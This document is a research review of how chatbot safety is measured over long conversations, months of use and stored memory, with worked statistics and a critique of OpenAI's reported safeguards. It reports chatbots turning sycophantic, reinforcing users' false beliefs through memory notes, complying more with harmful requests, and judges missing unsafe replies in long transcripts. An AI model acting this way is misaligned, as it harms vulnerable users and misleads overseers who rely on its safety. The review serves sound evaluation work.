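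Suppose researchers follow 100 conversations for up to 100 turns. In the invented results below, any conversation that stops early stops after turn 25, 50 or 75.

| Turns | No failure so far, at start | First failures | Ended without failure | Hazard | Still without failure (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 26–50 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 10% | 81% |
| 51–75 | 60 | 9 | 11 | 15% | 69% |
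| 76–100 | 40 | 8 | 32 | 20% | 55% |

The hazard is the chance that a conversation with no failure so far will have its first one in a given period. In the third period it is 9/60, or 15%. Researchers estimate the share of conversations still without a failure by multiplying the chances of getting through each period without one, here 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.55. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applied to dialogues of up to ten turns.

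Only 35 of the 100 conversations had a failure, but the method estimates that 45% would have had one by turn 100 if all had continued. The estimate assumes that conversations that end early would have been as risky as those that continue. That may be false in real logs, for example if users leave once they feel better. Fixed-length tests avoid this problem.

The hazard can fall even if models aren't becoming safer, because the conversations most likely to fail do so early. In *TAF-MED*, 53.7% of the conversations that began safely had an unsafe second reply. Of those with a safe second reply, 17% (224 of 1,350) had an unsafe third reply. The follow-up questions also differed, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models became three times safer. A hazard that rises even after the conversations most likely to fail have dropped out, as in the invented table, is stronger evidence of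 a change during the conversation.

To compare conditions, researchers can fit an equation to the hazard. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, did this for 84,540 runs of a task based on the marshmallow test, in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Their equation is

log(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = α_*t* + *X*β

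where *h* is the hazard at step *t*, α_*t* is the baseline for that step, *X* describes the condition and β is its effect. If a concession has β = 0.5, it raises a 10% hazard to about 15.5%. For a study of length, the baselines α_*t* matter most, because they show whether the hazard rises when the conditions stay the same. This equation gives a condition the same effect on the log-odds at every step. To find out whether a concession does more damage late in a conversation, researchers would have to add a term that lets β change over time.

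Bogdanov and colleagues ended a run as soon as the model took the reward. A safety test that ended at the first failure would miss any recovery. Suppose two chatbots have identical times to first failure, but one follows an unsafe reply with a safe one 80% of the time and the other only 10% of the time. Once they fail, the first gives an average of 1.25 unsafe replies in a row and the second gives ten. Researchers can see this difference only if they let the conversation continue after the first failure, as Salmani and Lewis did.

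### Logs, simulated users and human testers

Researchers can take conversations from logs, generate them with simulated users, or have people talk to the chatbot, but none of these sources is best in every respect.

| | Replayed logs | Simulated users | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real users' words, but they can't react to the new reply | Users react, but may become less lifelike over time | People react naturally, but usually play a role |
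| Control | Same final message in every condition | Same instructions, but conversations diverge | Testers vary in what they write and how hard they push |
| Cost | One new reply per test, but a long history to process | Two models and a judge at every turn | Hours of a person's time per conversation |
| Privacy | Serious risk, hard to remove in long logs | Little risk if the characters are invented | Manageable with invented stories and consent |

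Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing replayed logs. Moore and colleagues used software to remove names and other identifying details, and eight team members then checked the excerpts of up to 20 messages by hand. They couldn't check the longer histories reliably, so they didn't release those. Other researchers therefore can't download the data needed to repeat the test that found an effect of added history. Removing names can also affect the result. The software sometimes put full names with professional titles into casual chats, which could have made the conversations look like a test to the models.

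Long histories also make testing more expensive. Moore and colleagues spent an estimated $1,854 on 28 runs of GPT-5.4, which appear to include the tests with added history. About a third of that went to the judge. They ran most other models only once, for $34 to $228 each.

Simulated users make long live conversations practical, but their behavior may also change with length. In *DialogueForge* (2025), every model that imitated a human user became less convincing on one measure as dialogues grew from 6 to 12 turns, with Llama-3.3-70B's pass rate falling by 44%. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a later account of SIM-VAIL, reports that clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges as at least broadly plausible, but these conversations had no more than ten turns. Researchers should therefore have people rate the simulated user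 at each length. They should also score how hard the simulated user pushes, separately from the chatbot's replies, as Salmani and Lewis did.

Human testers are most useful for checking whether the other methods have missed something. At one minute per turn, 290 conversations of 200 turns would take nearly 1,000 hours per condition. Testers also generally have to play a role, for ethical reasons. Trials lasting weeks can observe ordinary users, but they measure change in the user rather than in the chatbot.

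### Checking the judge at every length

A model judge that becomes less accurate on long transcripts can create an apparent decline in safety or hide a real one. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that current models used as classifiers missed dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts. The 2025 survey *Beyond Single-Turn* also cites evidence that a judge's reliability can drift over the rounds of an adversarial conversation.

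Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of unsafe replies that it labels unsafe. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of safe replies that it labels safe. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge will report on average

θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Suppose the true rate rises from 30% in short conversations to 41% in long ones. The judge's specificity is 90% throughout, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. The reported rates will be 34% and 35%, which hides most of the decline. Changes in the judge's accuracy can also make a decline appear when none occurred. If the true rate stays at 30%, sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity falls from 90% to 75%, the reported rate will rise from 34% to about 45%.

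Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both kinds of accuracy from replies that people have labeled, then correcting the reported rate, *p̂*:

θ = (*p̂* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The correction works only if researchers estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ separately for each length. In the example with falling sensitivity, using the values from short conversations would give a long-conversation rate of 31%, when the true rate is 41%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the same mistake can reverse the result of a comparison between two models. Fiedler advises checking whether *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, a measure of the judge's overall quality, differs between the things being compared. Researchers can apply the same check to short and long conversations.

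To check the judge against clinicians, researchers could:

1. Draw replies at random from each length and kind of history. If unsafe replies are rare, add more that the judge has flagged, and weight the results to allow for this.
2. Have at least two clinicians rate each reply independently, without seeing the judge's label or knowing which model wrote it.
3. Calculate *q*₁ and *q*₀ for each length, with error bars.
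4. Correct each failure rate with its own values, and include their uncertainty in the final comparison.

The last step can matter a lot. If clinicians labeled 100 safe and 100 unsafe replies at each length in the example with falling sensitivity, uncertainty about the judge alone would give the estimated 11-point rise a margin of error of about ±10 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many labels.

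An 80,000-token history is about 60,000 words, or four hours of reading, so clinicians can't read all of it for every reply. In the replay test, the last ten turns are identical at every length, so clinicians can read only those turns and the new reply, without knowing how long the full history was. Researchers can give the judge the same excerpt so that longer transcripts can't reduce its accuracy. They should also score some replies with the full history, since a reply may be unsafe only because of something the user said much earlier.

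A check that takes less work is to place the same known unsafe reply at the end of short and long transcripts and see whether the judge flags it equally often. The check should cover each kind of failure in the study, because a judge can be less reliable on some than on others. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was .92 when it judged debates but .63 when it judged replies to questions based on false assumptions.

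Clinicians also disagree with one another. In the SIM-VAIL study, 27 clinicians provided 488 ratings of single turns, and two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only .41. The judge's ratings correlated slightly more strongly with a clinician's, at .49. The correction formula treats experts' labels as the truth, so it gives a false sense of precision when experts differ this much. Researchers should report the disagreement and check whether their conclusion holds under both stricter and more lenient ratings.

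### What a study should report

Readers need to know how much of the conversation the model received, since some products replace older messages with a summary. This technique is known as compaction, according to Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*. A study of conversation length should report at least:

- the model's exact version, the test dates, the system prompt and settings, and whether the researchers used an app or an API
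- length in both turns and tokens, and whether the product cut or summarized the history or used memory
- the source of the histories, who wrote the chatbot's earlier replies, and how topic, severity, persistence and concessions changed with length
- the definition of failure, with examples of borderline replies
- the failure rate at each length, with the numbers of replies, conversations and users behind it, and whether the same conversations appear at every length
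- the rule for ending a conversation, the number that ended early, the hazard in each period and the recovery rate
- the main comparison chosen in advance, the smallest change the study could reliably detect and the method used to allow for repeated users
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity at each length, and how often clinicians disagreed with each other

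## What changes over months and across separate chats?

Over months of use, a person may grow attached to a chatbot or lose touch with friends, the product may store more notes about that person, and the developer may replace the model. Any of these can make a chat in June more dangerous than one in January, even if every chat is short.

Researchers need different kinds of studies to measure changes in users, the effects of memory, and changes in the model. To learn whether a chatbot changes people, they have to randomly assign people to different chatbots and question them weeks later. To test memory, they can send a model the same message with and without stored notes, which requires no volunteers. To track changes in the model, they can run the same test conversations on each new version. Kirgis and colleagues did this and found GPT-5 more protective in October 2025 than in August.

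### Trials that follow users for weeks

Several randomized trials have followed people through weeks of regular chatbot use, and three of them compared different versions of a chatbot. MIT and OpenAI ran the first together. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reported its results, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analyzed the participants' conversations alongside those of ordinary ChatGPT users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested chatbots that try to befriend the user, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) tested sycophantic ones.

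| Trial | Participants | Use | What the researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 who finished, out of 2,539 recruited | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or open-ended topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Five levels of friendliness; emotional or political topics; memory on or off |
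| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks, 12 conversations of 7–20 turns | A sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot |

In the revised summary of their trial, Fang and colleagues report that neither the assigned voice nor the assigned topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups by total time spent using the chatbot, the heaviest users showed significant drops in contact with other people and increases in dependence and problematic use.

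That second finding is a correlation, because participants decided how long to chat beyond the daily minimum. Lonely people may use chatbots more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for what happened to them later. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and use the chatbot more, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had caused the loneliness. By contrast, in a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who sent a companion chatbot more messages had a slightly larger drop in loneliness.

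Phang and colleagues also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment weakens the comparison because participants spent more time with the voice versions. A voice user and a text user with equal hours may therefore be different kinds of people, and random assignment no longer makes them comparable.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks but spent less time with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the season or from taking part in a study. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a design that includes such a group. Some people chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, for three weeks while others play word games.

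### Friendly and sycophantic chatbots

Kirk and colleagues controlled friendliness by changing the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. They computed a direction in these activations that makes the model more likely to joke, show emotion, claim life experiences and take a personal interest in the user. Adding it made the model friendlier, and subtracting it made the model more formal. Participants couldn't easily undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently, though users often can when a system prompt sets the tone.

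On scales from 0 to 100, users of the friendly versions scored about 6 points higher than users of the formal ones on sadness when the week's conversations ended, 10 points higher on feeling understood, and 6 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship. But the friendly versions' lead in how engaging users found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Most of these effects peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and the most effusive version put some people off.

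Neither version measurably changed people's health. The estimated effect of friendliness on emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so even a small average effect is unlikely. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated politics.

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The evidence for growing attachment is mixed. Participants' sadness at the end of each week rose mainly in the last week, so the increase may partly reflect that they were about to lose the chatbot altogether. The researchers also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness rose over the month while their enjoyment fell, but about a quarter would fit that description if both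 trends were random noise. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative, and it found about one more person with this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a formal one.

The study's evidence on the amount of exposure is weaker than its evidence on friendliness. People who had chatted for a month had twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month.

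In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants discussed situations in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The preference for advice from close friends and family over advice from the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one (*d* = 0.19, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations). Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 (*d* = 0.20). Both effects are small. With a *d* of 0.2, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

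The sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others (*d* = −0.03), and it had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them. The shift in whom people turned to for advice appeared early and then persisted. It is unknown whether this shift would grow over a year.

In this trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood as the weeks went by. The chatbot could not have learned about them from one conversation to the next, because the researchers used one fixed version of GPT-4o and every conversation started without any history. The change most likely came from the users, who may have grown used to confiding in it.

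Regular use can also help people slightly. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a tool built to support well-being, loneliness fell a little faster over a university semester among people who had the tool (β = −0.03).

The main outcomes of all these trials concern users, not whether a chatbot's safeguards weakened. Even if a chatbot's failure rate stays constant, attachment could make those failures more dangerous, because an attached user sends more messages and may take an unsafe reply more seriously.

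### How memory can carry a false belief into a new chat

A typical memory system works in three steps, which Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe:

1. During or after a chat, a language model extracts short notes about the user.
2. When the user opens a new chat, the system retrieves notes that seem relevant.
3. It places them in the context, and the model reads them along with the user's new message.

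Storing information from one chat for use in later ones can remove a safeguard. Suppose a user writes that his doctor is poisoning him and the chatbot disputes it. If the system stores only "The user's doctor is poisoning him," the next chat begins with the accusation but omits the chatbot's objection.

Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested this with short simulated chats in which a user expresses a mistaken belief. They then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Their sycophancy score is the share of questions that the model answered correctly without context from the chat, but answered with the user's mistaken belief when it had that context. They compared three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) with giving the model the whole earlier chat.

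| What GPT-5.2 read before the question | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Context length can't explain this, because the Mem0 notes for the moral questions averaged only 47 tokens, far shorter than the chats they came from. If the product has kept the false belief and lost the correction, a person who starts a new chat to escape a long, troubled one could therefore get a worse answer than by staying in it.

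With Mem0, sycophancy on the moral questions was almost the same whether the chatbot in the original chat had supported the user (43.7%) or criticized the user's view (42.1%). Zep retained more of the criticism, and its rate was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after criticism. The rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9% when the simulated user accepted the criticism and withdrew the claim, which someone in a delusion is unlikely to do.

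Memory also improved answers when the user had been right. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrongly, accurate notes led it to the correct answer 72–87% of the time.

These systems are add-ons that software developers buy, and the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude may work differently. Part of the large effect on moral questions may also have an innocent explanation. A model that reads a note about the user's moral views might take it as a request to answer from that point of view, an interpretation that makes less sense for a chemistry question.

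### Memory from real users and neutral text

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students sent a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks, about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without context from these conversations, and measured how often the models failed to point out that the person asking was at fault. Adding a short profile of the user, like one a memory feature might write, increased these failures by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given the full conversations but not when given the profile.

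Because users are sometimes right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to suit invented users. Placing a profile of the matching user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it, so the models were not only adapting to the current user. A long stretch of neutral analytical text slightly lowered it. This comparison is close to the filler test that separates length from content, and here the personal content caused the harm.

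Memory can also weaken refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories of harm, chatbots with harmless personal memories complied with harmful requests more often than the same chatbots without memories. The increase was smallest with Mem0, although Mem0 had the highest sycophancy on moral questions in the test by Bensal and colleagues. Its brief notes may leave out the personal details that make a harmful request seem reasonable, but they also leave out corrections. A developer that tested only for harmful compliance or only for sycophancy could choose a design that makes the other worse.

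A stored note can lead to a bad answer in several ways. *PersistBench* (2026) separates notes about what users believe, how they see themselves and what they claim to be expert in. A note that someone like Allan Brooks had made a mathematical discovery could count as all three. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines how such notes arise. In its 1,600 tasks, an AI agent may accept a user's claim, write it down and rely on it in a later chat without access to the original conversation.

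By contrast, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had made no significant difference to participants' emotional or social health after four weeks, although they clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them. Memory did make them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. Most participants presumably had no dangerous belief for the memory to preserve, so the trial doesn't show that memory is harmless for people who have one.

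### Can memory carry a warning?

If a user mentions suicide on Monday and on Thursday writes only that he has given his dog to his sister, a chatbot that remembers Monday's conversation is more likely to recognize the danger. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide to the field, also lists tracking a user's progress as a benefit of memory.

Auditors already use earlier chats as context. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real mental health conversations, a model judge looks for sessions that a suicide detector missed. The judge receives summaries of the user's previous sessions but rates only the current one.

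The experiments above tested what happens when memory preserves a false belief or makes a harmful request look acceptable. They did not test whether a stored warning sign makes replies safer. Researchers could send a model the message about the dog with four different memories:

- no notes
- a note that the user likes gardening
- a note that the user recently spoke of wanting to die
- a note that the user believes his family is spying on him

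They would score whether the reply asks if he is safe and whether it suggests people he can turn to. The second score matters because a chatbot that has adopted the delusion might discourage him from contacting his sister. The researchers should also pair the warning note with an ordinary question about dinner, because users would have a good reason to switch the memory off if the model brought up suicide every time.

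The same method could connect memory tests to user trials. At the end of each week, researchers could copy the notes a product had stored about each consenting participant and send them to the model with a fixed set of test messages. If the replies got worse between week 1 and week 12 while the model stayed the same, the growing memory would be the cause.

### Why researchers can't compress months into a day

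A simulated user can write six months of messages in a few hours. This may be enough to test how a model responds to a growing memory, but it can't show whether a real user loses touch with friends or loses a job, because those changes happen in real time.

The chatbot itself can also change during a study. If every participant in a six-month study starts in January and the developer replaces the model in April, researchers can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of three months' use. They can address this by staggering the start dates. On the day of the update, some participants will be in their second week and others in their twelfth, so researchers can compare people with different amounts of experience on the same model. Researchers can also use one version throughout, but the results may then describe a model that few people still use. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their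 studies between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

Severe harm is also too rare for trials of this size to detect. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 has a severe crisis during a month of use. A month-long trial with 2,028 people would have an 18% chance of including at least one such crisis. If a more sycophantic chatbot doubled the risk to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trials therefore measure milder outcomes such as loneliness and attachment, and we don't know how well these predict a crisis.

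It would be unethical to recruit people with a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts and give some of them a chatbot expected to make things worse, though researchers could get more cases from a smaller trial that way. Even in a trial of ordinary adults, researchers have to step in when someone deteriorates, which interrupts the process they want to observe. Phang and colleagues add that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Developers therefore shouldn't run such experiments on their customers without telling them, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

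### Learning from ordinary use

A cohort study follows people who already use chatbots and records their use before anyone knows who will come to harm. It can last for years, but people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached only 439 of them (37.1%) about a year later. The study links sustained companionship with lower well-being through less contact with other people. It corrected statistically for dropout, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who left. If the people worst affected were the least likely to answer a second survey, the study could miss the most serious harm.

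Developers can track users over time without surveying them. Phang and colleagues tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months, using classifiers to detect signs such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. For users with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a line to the daily share of conversations containing each sign. Most lines were flat or sloped down, but a small group of users showed a steady increase. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in users' lives caused the increase. They selected each user on a day when that person's use was among the highest on the platform, so some decline afterwards would be expected.

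For rare harms, a case-control study is more practical. It starts with people who have already come to harm, finds similar users who haven't, and compares their logs from before the harm occurred. Suppose 120 of 200 harmed users had at least one conversation of more than 500 turns in the previous month, compared with 240 of 800 unharmed users. The odds ratio is

(120/80) / (240/560) = 3.5

When the harm is rare, this means users with such a conversation were about 3.5 times as likely to come to harm. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to follow a cohort of two million people to find 200 cases.

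The 3.5 figure still wouldn't prove that long conversations caused harm, because a person in crisis may talk for longer. Researchers could match harmed and unharmed users on how distressed their messages were several months earlier and on their total chatbot use. They then couldn't measure the effect of total use, but they could more fairly compare other factors, such as memory settings, model versions and how often the chatbot endorsed a false belief. The comparison would also include heavy but unharmed users, who are missing from the logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

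The researchers should confirm the harm from a source outside the chat, such as medical records that participants agree to share. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) cautions that a risky feature in a single chatbot reply is not enough evidence of psychological harm. If a study used the same classifier to find both the unsafe replies and the harmed users, any link between them might only reflect how the classifier labels chats.

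Adverse-event reporting, which drug regulators use for side effects, could reveal new problems sooner. Users, families and clinicians would report serious harm to a central body, with the date, the product and model version, whether memory was on, and the chat log if the user agreed to share it. These reports can show a sudden change, but not the rate of harm, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. If a product normally had about 30 reports a week, the count would usually vary by chance between 19 and 41, so 60 reports in the week after an update would justify an investigation.

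News coverage could cause the same jump, and may have done so in the reports that Morrin and colleagues analyzed. Developers could help rule this out by releasing updates to randomly chosen users first. Both groups would see the same news, so if reports rose only among users with the new version, the update would be the likely cause.

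## Which safeguards for long use have been added, and do they work?

Since August 2025, developers have retrained their chatbots, begun testing them in simulated long conversations, and added features that interrupt users or alert someone else. Most of the reported successes come from the companies' own measurements, and the few independent tests have had more mixed results.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

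On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 that it had retrained to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations."

OpenAI got the 95% figure from a new set of long conversations based on real-world scenarios, which it picked because models were likely to fail on them. According to the chart's caption, the user in these conversations asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The figure may therefore reflect only whether the model withheld instructions, not whether it encouraged delusions or dependence.

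OpenAI didn't publish the number of conversations, their length or its definition of "reliability." The definition matters because if 95% of replies were safe, a 200-reply conversation of this kind would contain about ten unsafe ones, but if 95% of whole conversations were free of unsafe replies, only one in 20 would contain any. OpenAI added that the new model's safety "holds up better" over long conversations, presumably compared with the August version, which could still mean a smaller decline.

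The same model scored lower on another hard test, which used requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 89.0%, up from 80.5% for the August version. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explained that the company's offline tests are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies by older models. So the October model's score depended on which difficult conversations OpenAI chose.

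OpenAI also estimated that in real use, replies that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in conversations about mental health emergencies and suicide, and about 80% less common where users showed emotional reliance. These estimates combine short and long conversations. They also depend on classifiers to find the relevant conversations, which are rare.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Heise's *ChatGPT* pointed out that it's unclear why OpenAI used GPT-4o for this comparison when it used the previous GPT-5 for its automated scores. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of ratings. If each had rated 80% of replies as desirable, two of them would have agreed 68% of the time by chance. OpenAI didn't publish the share they rated desirable, so their agreement could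 be well above chance or barely above it.

Some independent evidence supports the update. Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-5 much more protective in October than in August, though their conversations had only 20 turns. But when Moore and colleagues replayed harmed users' conversations, the later GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in only 70% of replies, and in fewer when it was given more history. Their standard was stricter than a ban on instructions, so this result doesn't contradict the 95% figure, but it shows that the figure could miss many replies that fail to discourage self-harm.

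### Simulated long conversations

OpenAI's newer system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include a test better suited to long use. A simulated user discusses mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm with the model and reacts to its replies. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) defines the score as the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. The table gives the self-harm scores from that card and from *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update.

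| Model | Score in May 2026 card | Score in August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | – | 91.1% |

Scores are comparable only within a column. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 11 points lower in the August card than in the May card, and OpenAI warns that its tests, graders and models change over time.

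Newer models aren't always safer, even within a column. The share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the drop in the self-harm score was statistically significant but released the model anyway, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during trials with real users and would look into the discrepancy.

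Those trials offer only weak reassurance. OpenAI had cautioned in November 2025 that such measurements have wide error bars, because bad replies are rare and the trials are fairly small. It estimates that about 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, which would be 500 in a trial of a million messages. If 1% of the replies to those messages were unsafe, that would be five replies, and a rise to seven or eight would be hard to distinguish from chance.

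The scores also don't measure whether safety declines during a conversation. A model that complied in 90% of its messages throughout would score the same as one that complied in every message in the first half and 80% of those in the second. OpenAI must have the transcripts, but it doesn't report how long the conversations were or where in them the failures occurred.

In September, OpenAI found no significant difference on these tests between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and their GPT-5.6 counterparts, according to its system card for the GPT-6 family. A month later, the company reported that newer models followed policy in about 99% of replies in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026. Digital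 Trends doesn't name the models, so it's hard to reconcile the 99% with the 90–91% in the August card. The article also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's tests measure whether a reply broke the rules, not whether it helped the person. A chatbot that pasted a helpline number into every message might score perfectly and still drive away someone in crisis.

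### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described a way to carry warnings from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalization.

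OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within a single conversation. It reported how much the rate of safe responses improved in its tests:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gave no starting rates and didn't say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A 50% improvement on a rate of 40% could mean 60% or 90%. Since the new rate can't exceed 100%, the starting rate could have been at most 67% if the gain was relative and at most 50% if it was in percentage points. ChatGPT would then have missed the intended response in at least a third of these difficult self-harm cases before the update. If OpenAI instead meant that failures fell by half, any starting rate is possible.

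The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI didn't describe the errors behind the lower score. An invented suicidal remark could make the chatbot needlessly cautious in later chats, while omitting a real one would leave those chats without the warning the summary is meant to provide.

The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a delusion like Allan Brooks's might never lead to one. OpenAI hasn't published how long it keeps the notes. Adam Raine's family says his disclosures to ChatGPT continued from December to April. If notes expired after a few weeks, most of that history would have been lost.

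OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations where usually no single message reveals the user's intent, and on the same prompts with safety information from other conversations added. It reported significant gains on every set. There is no known independent test of the summaries.

### Changing the model during a conversation

In the October 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT now also rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The new model still receives the old one's replies, so rerouting works only if the new model can respond differently.

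In replay tests, Claude Opus 4.5 usually did this in conversations about suicide and self-harm but rarely in ones that may have been sycophantic. Routing may therefore work better for an obvious crisis than for a delusion built up through flattery. OpenAI's post doesn't include the share of sensitive conversations that the system detects or how late it reroutes them.

OpenAI has also retired GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. This removes the model that generated most of the replies in the harmed users' logs, but takes a familiar companion away from people who used it without harm.

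### Break reminders and the three-hour rule

ChatGPT shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. Common Sense Media tested them in its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the group found failures in five key areas. Its testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 conversations, both in chats that lasted about 90 minutes, according to Lebanon24's Arabic-language report *ChatGPT يواجه انتقادات بسبب المراهقين...اليكم السبب*. We can't tell how many reminders there should have been without knowing how many of the chats were long.

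According to OpenAI figures reported by Lebanon24, teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. OpenAI also reported that about half of the conversations with a reminder ended or paused within five minutes.

The last figure has no comparison group. If sessions that reach a reminder would otherwise last another 30 minutes on average and end at random moments, about 15% would end within five minutes anyway. If they would last only another five minutes on average, about 63% would. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random group of users and also check whether people came back ten minutes later.

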